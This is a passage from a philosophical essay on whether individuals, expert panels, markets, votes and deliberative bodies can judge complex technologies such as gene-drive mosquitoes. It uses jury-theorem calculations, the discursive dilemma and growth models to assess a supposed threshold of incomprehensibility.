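The philosopher of science Heather Douglas agrees with Millgram that specialisation is a serious problem, but thinks outsiders can demand more from experts than he allows. *Resisting the great endarkenment* (Douglas, 2018) arranges experts along a spectrum. At one end are chess players, whom anyone can judge by their results. Mechanics and dentists come close, since customers usually find out fairly soon whether the car runs or the tooth has stopped hurting. At the other end are ecologists, toxicologists, epidemiologists and climate scientists, who study systems with so many influences that it may be years before anyone knows whether their advice worked.

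Douglas argues that experts of the last kind should have to explain their judgements to non-experts. They don't need to lay out all their evidence, but they should be able to say why they hold a view and why they reject the alternatives. She admits that some frauds talk very well, and suggests looking for people who respond to criticism and new evidence.

Millgram answers that some experts are good at their work and bad at explaining it. He once had lunch with a painter whose pictures contained intelligent jokes about philosophy, and found him remarkably inarticulate about them. The painter thought in images, so it was unfair to ask him for arguments. This is convincing about painters, but a toxicologist advising on a chemical already works with claims and reasons. If she can't give any, a minister has good grounds to ask somebody else.

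Millgram draws a better objection from his experience of teaching philosophy. When he presents an argument and asks a bright class for objections, the students keep producing them until he says it is time to move on. Some objections are fatal and others are beside the point, but it takes long experience to tell which. A minister who hears a toxicologist's explanation and then a rival's criticisms is in the same position as the students. Douglas's requirement can therefore expose people who have no reasons, but it does much less to help anyone choose between two people who both have some.

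Douglas also rejects the idea that people are serial hyperspecialisers by nature. Few academics change fields after spending nearly a decade establishing themselves in one, and she suspects that radical career changes are rare elsewhere too. She argues that fields are isolated partly because universities reward narrow work. She would like departments to give interdisciplinary journals the same weight as specialised ones and to value researchers who can explain their work to outsiders. These changes would take time to have an effect, and a government that had to make a decision this year would have to rely on the experts it already has.

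### People and methods that cross between fields

Outsiders would have less to fear from isolated experts if some people belonged to more than one field. Douglas describes an intermediate level called interactional expertise, being fluent enough to talk with specialists in their own language without being able to do their research. It resembles the knowledge of the passive polymath. She warns that acquiring it takes a lot of work, and that the problem may have changed by the time enough people have learned the right combination of fields.

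Lumsden and Ulatowski also consider people who are full specialists in several things at once, which they call parallel hyperspecialisation. Such people may never combine their different kinds of knowledge, so the two don't offer parallel hyperspecialisation as a cure for the difficulty committees have in integrating expertise. They imagine two physicists who both play golf. One uses her knowledge of wind and humidity to plan her shots. The other has to shut physics out of his mind on the course and think only in the terms his coach taught him. A government that appoints someone with doctorates in genetics and ecology might get either kind of person.

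Fields can also share methods. Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, argues that Millgram partly ignores how general some theories and techniques are. Game theory, Darwinian explanation and Bayesian statistics (the method of updating odds that Goldman uses) all appear in many disciplines. An economist who has used game theory to study competing firms can follow much of a biologist's paper on competing animals. Shared methods are probably the best reason to doubt that fields are growing steadily more opaque to one another. But a flaw in a shared method affects every field that uses it, so agreement between those fields is less independent than it looks.

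People who share neither training nor methods may still work out a limited common language. The historian Peter Galison drew on anthropologists' descriptions of peoples who traded without sharing a language or agreeing on what the goods meant, and who often developed a pidgin, a simplified language just good enough for trade. Galison saw physicists, engineers and instrument makers doing the same in what he called "trading zones". A theorist and an experimenter could agree on how to describe a measurement while thinking very differently about what it meant. Schliesser points out that Millgram knows about these pidgins and would like philosophers to help design better ones.

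The coronavirus dispute eventually produced some exchange of this kind. Katherine Randall and colleagues (2021), whose team included a historian, engineers and an atmospheric chemist, investigated why medical guidance treated only particles smaller than five thousandths of a millimetre as airborne. *How did we get here* traces the figure to research on tuberculosis, where it marked the particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Later writers mistook it for the limit on the size of particles that can float, although much larger ones can. Anyone can follow this explanation. The mistake lasted for decades because few people read both the tuberculosis research and the research on how particles float, though someone trained in either field could have understood the other.

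But a pidgin does not let its users check each other's work. A trader can agree on a price for a fur without being able to tell whether it will last. In *Synthetic Philosophy within the division of Labor* (2024), Schliesser accepts that most of what even well-educated scholars believe about other fields rests on authority, and that this makes any expertise vulnerable to impostors.

### Millgram's own answer

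Nguyen proposed judging a whole field by what happens to the people who use its results. If doctors rely on a laboratory's blood tests and their patients recover, the doctors have reason to trust the laboratory without knowing how the tests work. Millgram likes this idea but thinks success and failure are hard to assign. Nuclear engineers rely on physics, and their reactors run. This is evidence for the parts of physics they use but not for string theory, and an outsider probably doesn't know which parts the engineers use.

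He therefore suggests looking at all the users of a field together. If medicine, agriculture and fisheries science all began to have trouble with results that depend on statistics, someone could trace the connections back and look for a fault in the statistical methods, or in the simplified version of them that those fields received. Millgram calls the goal "refractive equilibrium", a state in which no field concludes that it would do better to get its information from different fields. The name compares information to light, which bends as it passes from one material into another.

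This check has an advantage over the others, because nobody has to understand every field to notice that several of them are having trouble with the same supplier. It can also detect faults that no individual expert would report. But fields can be in equilibrium and still be wrong. The ratings of mortgage securities satisfied analysts and investors, so by Millgram's definition nothing needed fixing until house prices fell. The people who wrote infection-control guidance had managed for decades without much help from aerosol physics, and they saw little reason to look for any.

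Millgram presents refractive equilibrium as a method that philosophers still need to develop. He expects them to be most useful in fields that rely heavily on argument. The method also needs a history of successes and failures in several fields before any pattern can appear. It is therefore better suited to a technology that governments can withdraw than to the first release of a gene drive, when the trouble that would reveal a mistake might already be spreading.

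## Whether a group can judge what none of its members understands

Suppose a health minister has found a geneticist, an ecologist and an epidemiologist whom she has good reason to trust. She still has to turn their answers into one decision about gene-drive mosquitoes, and none of the four understands everything relevant to it. According to the fifth premise of the threshold argument, a group cannot judge what none of its members can judge. If that is true, the four cannot judge the matter together, however trustworthy the experts are. But if the premise is false, society might judge technology well even if Millgram is right that no specialist can assess the whole.

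### How prices use knowledge that nobody has in full

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described people together solving a problem that none of them could solve alone. He argued against central planning on the grounds that planners would need knowledge that exists only in scattered pieces to run an economy well. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics cannot convey such facts to a central board, because they lump together things whose differences matter.

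In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes. The buyers who find out first offer more for the remaining supply, and the price rises. A manufacturer who has never heard of the mine sees the higher price and uses less tin, or switches to a substitute. The substitute then becomes more expensive too, so people buy less of it. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. They would do the same if somebody had found a profitable new use for tin, and they don't need to know which happened.

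The outcome resembles what one person with all the information might have chosen, so premise 5 is false for at least one kind of collective problem, deciding how to share out scarce materials.

Prices are much less useful for judging whether a technology should exist, because they reflect only the costs and benefits that buyers and sellers take into account. From 1923, American oil companies sold petrol containing lead, which was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. The price reflected the cost of the lead and what drivers would pay for a smoother engine, but not the damage to the brains of children who breathed the fumes, since the children were not party to the sale. Drivers kept buying leaded petrol for decades, and their purchases gave no sign of this harm.

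A government can tax a harm so that prices reflect it, but somebody has to identify the harm first. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein (2008) gives a hypothetical example in *Epistemic Democracy and the Social Character of Knowledge*. Fishermen notice that their catches are shrinking and ask their local government for help. Scientists find that the water is warming, and after decades of research they and their colleagues elsewhere trace this partly to carbon dioxide. Engineers work out how much of it comes from cars, economists suggest a petrol tax, and activists press politicians to pass one. The market's role begins only after this, when it determines how hauliers adjust their pay and who bears the higher cost of deliveries.

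Hayek was mainly concerned with the adjustments at the end of this story. He conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, but added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Voting can also make a group more accurate than its members. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose that each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is more than one half, and that the voters' chances of being right are independent of one another. The majority of an odd number of voters, *n*, is then right with probability

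$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

This probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, while correct votes accumulate. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

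Independence is hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, their votes are still correlated if they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. A very large group is then only as reliable as the evidence and methods its members share. If the shared evidence is misleading in one case in ten, a million voters will still be wrong in about one case in ten. An experiment on caged mosquitoes that misrepresents what happens in the wild would mislead a parliament of 600 as easily as a committee of six.

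Condorcet's theorem does not refute premise 5, because it assumes that every voter is already better than a coin toss on the question. When a decision involves several sciences, people may well be worse than that. Fuerstein points out that ignorance usually biases people in one direction instead of scattering their votes. For example, voters who have never heard that a candidate is a racist assume he isn't, and so they elect him.

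The theorem also takes the options as given. If every proposal on the ballot is bad, a well-informed majority will pick the least bad one. Fuerstein therefore thinks most of the intellectual work in a democracy happens before anybody votes, when people reduce countless possible policies to a few.

### The discursive dilemma

A decision about technology usually rests on several questions, and the majority's answers to them can contradict one another. In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, the philosopher Christian List imagines three experts who must decide whether the average level of fine particles in a city's air exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre, whether such a level would significantly increase respiratory disease, and whether the residents are therefore at increased risk. To keep the logic simple, suppose that the residents are at increased risk only if the answers to the first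 two questions are both yes.

| | Is the level above 50? | Would that cause disease? | Are residents at increased risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

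No way of counting votes removes the problem entirely. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a group cannot guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions while meeting three conditions. It must accept any combination of opinions its members hold, as long as each member is consistent. It must give everyone's opinion equal weight. It must settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question.

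Most committees could give up the last condition. They could vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion that the residents are at increased risk. But if the same three people, with the same opinions, voted on the conclusion alone, they would report that the residents are not at increased risk. If they voted on the pollution level and the residents' risk, and derived from these whether high pollution causes disease, they would have to report that it does not, although two of the three think it does.

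A group can even adopt a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose there are three premises instead of two, and each expert rejects a different one. All three experts then reject the conclusion, but each premise has a majority of two to one, so a group that votes on the premises must accept the conclusion. Whether the group's judgement is good depends on how reliable its members are about the premises.

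### Dividing the premises among specialists

In List's most important result for the threshold argument, a group divides the premises among panels of specialists. Each panel votes only on its own premise, and the group derives its conclusion from the panels' answers. Each panel is smaller than the whole group and so loses some of the benefit of numbers, but the division still improves the group's judgment if specialising makes people sufficiently more accurate. List calculates that for 50 people and two premises, accuracy has to rise only from 60% to about 64%.

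Suppose that releasing a gene drive is right only if three things are true: the drive will suppress the mosquitoes, fewer mosquitoes will mean less malaria, and no harmful competitor will replace them. Nine generalists, each right about any premise 60% of the time, vote on all three. Their majority is right about any one premise 73.3% of the time. If mistakes about different premises are independent, the majority is right about all three with probability

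$$0.733^3 \approx 0.39$$

Now divide nine specialists into three panels of three, and suppose that each specialist is right 85% of the time about her own premise. A panel is right if all three members are, or if exactly two are:

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 0.939$$

All three panels are then right with probability

$$0.939^3 \approx 0.83$$

| Who judges | Chance of being right about all three premises |
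|---|---|
| One generalist | 22% |
| One specialist who guesses outside her field | 21% |
| Nine generalists, voting on every premise | 39% |
| Three panels of three specialists | 83% |

None of the nine specialists could judge this decision alone, since each would be right about all three premises only about one time in five. Together they are right more than four times in five, so premise 5 is false of this group if the assumptions hold. Each specialist need only be right about 66% of the time for the group to do better than the generalists.

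How the votes are combined matters as much as the expertise. If the nine generalists voted directly on whether to release the drive, and all three premises were true, a majority would approve it only about 3% of the time, because few of them would be right about all three premises. However, they would almost never approve a mistaken release, so a committee that is more worried about a harmful release than a missed opportunity might reasonably prefer this method.

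The specialists still do far better than the generalists if everyone on a panel trained in the same place and always makes the same mistakes. Three members are then no better than one, and the group is right about all three premises 61% of the time.

Overlooking a premise does more damage. Suppose the decision also depends on a fourth question, such as whether the mosquitoes will evolve resistance. It is no harder than the others, but nobody has assigned it to a panel. If the group's answer to it is no better than a coin toss, the chance of being right about everything falls by half, from 83% to 41%. With a fourth panel of equally good specialists, it would have fallen only to 78%.

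Specialists who overlook the fourth question would still be right about all four 41% of the time, compared with 29% for nine generalists who notice it. If the specialists overlook two questions and the generalists notice both, each group would get every question right about 21% of the time. A generalist may therefore be more useful for noticing missing questions than for answering them.

It is generous to assume that a group does as well as a coin toss on a question it has overlooked, because the group usually takes an answer for granted. The analysts who rated mortgage securities before 2008 assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country. The assumption was harmless in most years, but disastrous when prices did fall nationwide.

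### When the premises depend on one another

The example also treats the premises as separate, but most of the pathways to harm that Connolly and colleagues listed depend on how well the drive suppresses the mosquitoes. In *Democracy and Complexity* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Innerarity similarly writes that complex problems have many dimensions and "cannot be tackled in parts".

Fuerstein imagines a country where every voter is an expert in one field of policy and ignorant of the rest. A challenger has better proposals than the incumbent in almost every field, but economists expect her economic plan to cause a crisis. If voters consult only their own expertise, she wins easily. The crisis then leaves no money for her health reforms and changes what the schools need to teach, so the other experts turn out to be wrong even about their own fields. The vote also counted how many fields she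 was better in, although her failure in one outweighed her successes in all the others.

Fuerstein's remedy is for the experts to talk before they vote. The health specialists don't have to learn economics, but they have to hear that a crisis is likely and ask what it would do to hospitals. An interdependent problem can therefore still be divided among panels, but they have to exchange results and sometimes revise their answers.

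This weakens the claim, made in defence of premise 5, that somebody has to understand all the findings to check that they fit together. An editor who was not an expert in either field could have exposed the gap by asking the two groups of mortgage analysts what each assumed about national house prices, although she would have had to think of the question.

### Who decides which premises matter

The economist Glen Weyl argues in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019) that experts are poorly placed to notice everything they have left out. A formal model has to omit most of the world to be useful, and Weyl thinks the omissions often reflect its builders' limited experience. Before the financial crisis, regulators moved in the same circles as bankers and seldom met the borrowers who were taking on too much debt. The economists who designed auctions of radio frequencies assumed that bidders would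 not coordinate, and some bidders made a great deal of money by coordinating.

Weyl wants experts to explain their designs simply enough for outsiders to criticise them while there is still time to make changes. If the public can judge only the final results, a disaster has to happen before anybody reconsiders the design.

His examples are all failures that people now understand, so they don't show how often wider consultation would have caught the problem in advance. Consultation can also introduce false premises. In Burkina Faso, any open discussion of the modified mosquito project would have included rumours that the mosquitoes were meant to sterilise people. A good procedure has to let outsiders raise questions without letting the loudest of them decide the answers.

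Americans argued about this division of labour in the 1920s. The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote two books attacking the ideal of the "omnicompetent citizen" who has an informed opinion on every public question. He wrote that he spent most of his working time following public affairs and still could not do what democratic theory expected of him. *Public Opinion* (1922) proposed that bureaus of independent experts should supply officials with reliable information. *The Phantom Public* (1925) argued that the public should intervene only in crises, when people could choose a side by outward signs, such as which side was willing to submit to an open inquiry. Goldman's novice looks for similar signs.

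Replying in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey accepted much of what Lippmann said about citizens' ignorance but doubted that experts could rule well on their own. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to mend it. Experts who lose touch with citizens stop knowing which problems need solving. Dewey thought citizens don't need to do the research themselves, but they must be able to judge how other people's findings bear on their common concerns.

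Lippmann and Dewey disagreed less than their reputations suggest, and the historian Michael Schudson argued in 2008 that later writers had largely invented the "debate" between them. In List's terms, Lippmann was mostly right about who should answer technical questions, and Dewey about who should help choose them. The fishermen in Fuerstein's story support Dewey's point, because they noticed their shrinking catches before any scientist looked for the cause. But people can't notice some harms until it is too late. Nobody felt the ozone layer thinning, and parents could not see what lead was doing to their children, so specialists with instruments had to raise those questions.

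### Correct decisions that citizens cannot follow

Suppose a group of specialists reaches the right answer 83% of the time, but nobody outside the group can tell why. Fuerstein calls this "governance by black box", in which citizens cannot see how reasons lead to policies. They cannot challenge a decision with reasons of their own, so from their point of view the government's power is arbitrary. On this objection, collective judgement requires more than accuracy.

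Innerarity has made unintelligibility a central problem of democratic theory. *No democracy without comprehension* (2021) argues that democracies expect far more political competence of citizens than citizens have, and that democratisation itself makes society more complex. This is plausible, since a decision that has to take account of more people's interests is harder to follow. Innerarity considers better-informed individuals, strategies for simplifying politics, and reliance on experts as remedies, but each closes only part of the gap. He prefers to organise people's intelligence better through cooperation and institutions, and insists that decisions must remain intelligible enough for citizens to oversee them. However, this "collective intelligence" is not yet a procedure that a health ministry could adopt.

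Dividing a decision into premises partly meets Dewey's requirement. A ministry that publishes each panel's question, answer and vote makes its reasoning visible, even if no reader can check all of it. An ecologist can challenge the answer about wetlands and a village nurse can challenge the malaria figures, so citizens can divide the work of criticism as the experts divided the work of judgement. This is less than Dewey wanted, because nobody grasps the whole, but it is much better than a decision published without its reasoning. Hayek's market offers nothing similar, since a manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise cannot ask for the reasons.

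### The climate panel

Governments have tried to build institutions that combine expertise on this scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways of limiting it. The panel assesses published research and does none of its own. Volunteer authors write the drafts, and outside experts and governments comment on them. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, none of whom could have written it alone. They cited more than 14,000 publications and received over 78,000 comments. Government delegates then approved the summary line by line.

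Climate scientists' forecasts of temperature have done well. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including some from the first four IPCC reports, with the warming observed afterwards. Ten were consistent with it. The number rose to 14 after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. This is strong evidence that a group can get a very complicated matter right when its knowledge is divided among its members. However, it mainly tests the physical science, which can be checked against thermometer readings. Many other parts of the IPCC reports lack such a clear check.

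In its best-known mistake, the IPCC's group on the effects of climate change wrote in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. It had taken the claim from a campaign group's report instead of the scientific literature. Some reviewers questioned the date, but an independent review in 2010 found that the group had not dealt adequately with the comments. The IPCC withdrew the claim that year. It already had the knowledge to prevent the mistake, since most of its glacier specialists were in the physical science group, which had made no such claim.

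The same assessment also projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, without counting any future acceleration in the flow of the great ice sheets. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer (2012) attributed the lack of a projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet partly to new findings that had made scientists less certain, and partly to how the IPCC had chosen its writing groups and how these worked together. The report did state what it had left out, so a careful reader knew that 59 centimetres was not an upper limit. The next assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for the ice and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres.

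The IPCC's rules require it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, so it combines findings but leaves the final judgement to others.

### The Danish consensus conferences

In Denmark, citizens without special knowledge took on more of that judgement. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held its first lay consensus conference in 1987. Richard Sclove (1996) describes the method in *Town Meetings on Technology*. The Board advertised for volunteers and chose about 15 people of different ages, occupations and backgrounds. They read briefing papers and met for two weekends to draw up their questions. They then questioned experts and interest groups in public over several days and withdrew to write a report. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not change its recommendations.

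Here the lay members chose the premises and the experts supplied most of the answers, much as Dewey would have wished. Sclove reports that the conferences influenced Danish legislation. Parliament excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme, limited employers' and insurers' use of genetic screening, and banned food irradiation except for dry spices.

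It is harder to say whether these were good decisions. An international expert committee had concluded in 1980 that irradiated food was safe at the usual doses. People can accept that a process is safe and still doubt that they need it, or suspect that producers will use it to sell food that is no longer fresh, so the Danes would seem to have decided badly only if safety had been the sole question. In 1999 the European Union's list of foods that every member state must allow companies to irradiate contained only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings. The Danes had anticipated European policy, but this doesn't prove that they or the European Union were right.

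The conferences show that people without special training can produce coherent recommendations about a technical subject in a few weeks, and that legislators may take those recommendations seriously. Their influence depends on the institution around the conference. David Guston (1999) evaluated the first such conference in America, on telecommunications, and found that the participants had learned a good deal but had little effect on policy. The Danish Board lost its status as a public body in 2012 and continued as an independent foundation.

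### Where premise 5 still holds

Premise 5 is false as a general rule. Markets allocate tin without anyone understanding the whole supply, panels of specialists can be far more accurate than any of their members, and the IPCC has forecast warming well. None of this required a person who understood everything, and a society without such people could in principle judge most technologies.

The premise is closer to the truth for decisions that a group cannot divide well. A group is likely to fail if an important question lies between its members' fields and nobody thinks to ask it, or if the answers to different questions depend on one another but the panels share only their conclusions. It is more likely to keep failing if nobody discovers its mistakes, as can happen when an ecosystem is damaged slowly.

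A group judging a gene-drive release has some of what it needs. Connolly and colleagues' 46 pathways are a serious attempt to list the questions, and because so many of them depend on suppression, the panels can see what information to exchange. But they lack a reliable way to discover mistakes in time to reverse them. A minister could reasonably trust a well-organised group to judge a small, confined field trial, but have much less confidence in its judgement of a release that nobody can reverse.

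She would also have to decide how much harm to a wetland to accept in order to save children's lives. Condorcet's theorem and List's calculations apply only to questions with a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. If this question has such an answer, there is no agreed test for who is better than chance at finding it. If it has none, no amount of knowledge would settle the question, even if one person had all of it.

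## Whether a gradual loss of understanding has a threshold

A technology becomes harder for a group to judge as it raises more questions and as the answers depend more on one another. This difficulty could grow for centuries without reaching a threshold, just as people age without becoming old on a particular day. The argument for a threshold of incomprehensibility holds only if the loss of understanding is more like the cooling of water, which is gradual until the water freezes at a particular temperature.

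### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that one person can master one unit of knowledge. A certain decision requires half a unit today, and the requirement doubles every 20 years. After *t* years it is

$$R = 0.5 \times 2^{t/20}$$

| Year | Units required | People needed | Pairs of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
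| 100 | 16 | 16 | 120 |

One person is enough until year 20. By year 100 the decision needs 16 people, who have 120 possible pairs to coordinate.

A simpler decision that starts at one hundredth of a unit exceeds what one person can understand after about 133 years, because 0.01 has to double about 6.6 times to reach 1. A government might therefore need a committee to judge gene drives more than a century before it needed one for bed nets. Because different kinds of decisions pass this point at different times, there is no single year in which society stops understanding its technology.

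Better abstractions can postpone these dates. If new knowledge doubles what a decision requires every 20 years and better abstractions halve it every 40, the requirement doubles only every 40 years, and one person is enough until year 40. If abstractions halve it every 20 years, it never grows. Jones's data on inventors do not show whether the requirement for judging grows, or how fast.

Even for a single decision, little changes in year 20. One person can still know 97% of what the decision requires in year 21, and 71% in year 30. If judgement worsens in proportion to what is missing, it declines slowly. It could decline suddenly if the missing 3% included the one question on which everything else depended, such as whether house prices could fall nationwide. But people can overlook such a question long before the total becomes too much to learn.

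### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* defines a mathematical singularity as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The equation above has no such point. It describes exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, so the requirement becomes enormous but is always finite.

An exponential curve also looks much the same from every point along it. In this model, the requirement doubles every 20 years, so people in year 40 and year 400 could both sincerely report that knowledge had just exploded. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (1995), the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon remarks that every generation feels it lives "on the cusp of chaos", yet people often manage well in the end.

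Hyperbolic growth does have a singularity. Suppose the requirement takes 20 years to double the first time, then 10, then 5, and so on. It follows the equation

$$R = \frac{20}{40 - t}$$

The requirement is 1 unit in year 20, 2 in year 30 and 4 in year 35. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many occur before year 40, when no number of experts would be enough. This happens when the speed of growth is proportional to the square of the quantity rather than to the quantity itself.

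The physicist Victor Yakovenko describes a simple way to recognise hyperbolic growth in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). If a quantity *N* grows hyperbolically, a graph of 1/*N* against time is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. If *N* grows exponentially, 1/*N* falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

World population grew almost hyperbolically for about three centuries. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to some 2,000 years of estimates and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, and that the real margin of error was five and a half years either way. That day has now passed, and a little over 8 billion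 people are alive. The forecasts were fairly accurate until about 1993, but people had started choosing to have fewer children. On Yakovenko's graph, the line from 1700 to 2000 points to a singularity in 2030, but the data then bend away from it.

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette estimated a date of 2052 for the singularity, give or take ten years, although the percentage growth rate of the population had been falling since 1970. A good fit to a hyperbola is therefore weak evidence that anything will happen on the predicted date. It mainly shows that the pattern of growth has to change before then.

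There is also reason to doubt that knowledge could follow a hyperbola for long. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that when growth feeds on itself, it can reach a singularity only if the time each round takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If scientists have to wait a season for a field trial and then read one another's results, a round of discovery cannot become arbitrarily short. The amount to know could still grow faster than exponentially, since the paper also describes quantities that do so without reaching a singularity.

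*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from February 2026, gives a date for something very close to the threshold of incomprehensibility. It fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and finds that only one, the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour, points to a finite date, in 2034. The post interprets this date as the moment when humans lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines. But a count of papers measures researchers' interest in a topic, not anyone's ability to judge it. The comparison with the other four measures is also unfair, because two of them, test scores and AI's share of new code, can't exceed 100% and so can never approach infinity.

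### When adding experts stops helping

Steady growth can still produce a sharp break if it pushes something else past a limit, and coordination is a good candidate. Suppose that keeping up with each colleague takes 2% of a person's capacity. If all *n* members of a team consult one another, together they can cover

$$n \times \bigl(1 - 0.02\,(n-1)\bigr)$$

units of knowledge. Sixteen people then cover 11.2 units instead of 16. A team of 25 covers 13, and so does a team of 26. After that, each new member takes up more of the others' capacity than she contributes. The decision in the table requires more than 13 units from about year 94, and no team of this kind, however large, can judge it from then on.

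This threshold is real, but it depends on everyone having to consult everyone else. Twenty people in five teams of four, with only the team leaders consulting across teams, can cover 18.4 units, which is enough for year 100. But most members then learn about other teams' work only through their leaders, who may pass on conclusions without the assumptions behind them. The analysts who rated mortgage securities before 2008 failed in roughly this way.

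The archaeologist Joseph Tainter thinks whole societies face this kind of growing burden. In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), he argues that people solve problems by adding specialists, institutions and rules, which all take resources to maintain. They start with solutions that use few resources and work well, so later ones use more and achieve less. Eventually, the resources needed for extra complexity outweigh its benefits, and the society becomes vulnerable to collapse, which Tainter defines as a rapid loss of complexity.

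One of his examples is American health care. He divides life expectancy by the percentage of national income spent on health, and finds that this measure of productivity fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. He explains that doctors first overcame the diseases that cost little to overcome, and notes that the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000.

The figure is less alarming than it sounds. Americans' life expectancy rose by about 15 years over the same period, and the measure doesn't count the benefit of treatments that relieve pain without prolonging life. It would also fall if people became richer and chose to spend more of their income on health. Diminishing returns mean that the next dollar achieves less than the last one, but it can still achieve something.

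Tainter's historical cases do not share a breaking point either. After the crises of the third century, Roman emperors doubled the army and raised taxes to pay for it. Peasants abandoned their land, and the western empire fell in 476. The Byzantine Empire, its eastern continuation, nearly fell to Arab armies in the seventh century and then simplified itself, a much rarer response. It cut soldiers' pay and gave them land instead, merged civil government into the army, and later almost doubled in size. The states of early modern Europe spent more and more on wars that settled little, but found colonies and then fossil fuels to pay for them, which Tainter attributes partly to luck.

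A theory that fits all three outcomes can identify a risk but cannot predict when it will be realised. The eastern empire inherited the same expensive form of government as the western one but survived the fifth century, so the cost of complexity cannot be the whole explanation for Rome's fall. The emperors ran out of money, but there is little sign that they failed to understand their government.

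Even if returns to complexity have a peak, people may not notice when they pass it, because the curve is almost flat near its top. A review of Tainter's work, published on the website Resilience, says it is "open to interpretation" whether technological society has reached this peak.

### Homer-Dixon's ingenuity gap

Homer-Dixon's theory is closer to the threshold argument because it is about ideas. By "ingenuity" he means ideas that people apply to practical problems, whether technical, such as breeding a crop for dry soil, or social, such as reforming a water authority. When a resource becomes scarce, a society needs a certain amount of ingenuity to keep its people as satisfied as before. If it supplies less, it has an ingenuity gap.

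He argues that scarcity can widen the gap by raising the requirement and reducing the supply. It raises the requirement by making problems more complicated and urgent. It reduces the supply by leading powerful groups to block reforms that threaten them, and by diverting money from long-term research to emergencies. If the gap becomes bad enough to cause violence, investors take their money out and the supply falls further. This vicious circle could produce a sudden break. A country just short of that point might recover from a drought that would ruin a country just past it.

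But the break would come at different times in different countries. In 1980, according to Homer-Dixon, sub-Saharan Africa had about 45 research scientists and engineers per million people, compared with 2,900 in developed countries. He expected the world to divide increasingly into societies that could supply enough ingenuity and those that could not.

He admits he has no precise measure of ingenuity. He also counts ideas without regard to their quality, so a thousand bad proposals would increase a society's supply of ingenuity. Without a measure, an ingenuity gap is hard to tell from an ordinary failure of government, because any unsolved problem could count as evidence that a society needed more ideas.

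In *Are We Running Out of Ingenuity?* (2005), the philosopher James Gerrie makes a different objection to Homer-Dixon's 2000 book, also called *The Ingenuity Gap*. He argues that the book confuses a lack of ingenuity with poor choices about technology. People who want large houses and heavy cars need more ingenuity to supply the materials than they would if they wanted less. Homer-Dixon knows this, but Gerrie thinks the metaphor of a gap encourages people to increase the supply of ideas instead of reducing the need for them.

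The possibility of simplifying is also a good objection to the threshold argument. A government that finds it cannot judge a self-spreading gene drive can choose a version designed to die out after a few generations, or buy bed nets instead. The Byzantines survived by reducing what their government had to do. But this simplification left few people with more than basic reading and arithmetic, and Tainter describes a literature of little more than the lives of saints.

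### Queues and lost skills

Homer-Dixon also worries about delays between needing an idea and having it. If new technologies arrive faster than people can assess them, a gradual change can produce a true singularity. Suppose that a ministry can assess ten technologies a year, one at a time, that they arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from arrival to verdict, in years, is

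$$W = \frac{1}{10 - a}$$

where *a* is the average number that arrive each year. With five arrivals a year, a verdict takes about ten weeks. With nine it takes a year, and with 9.9 it takes ten years. At ten or more the average has no limit, because the backlog keeps growing. This is a hyperbola, even if arrivals increase by only one a decade.

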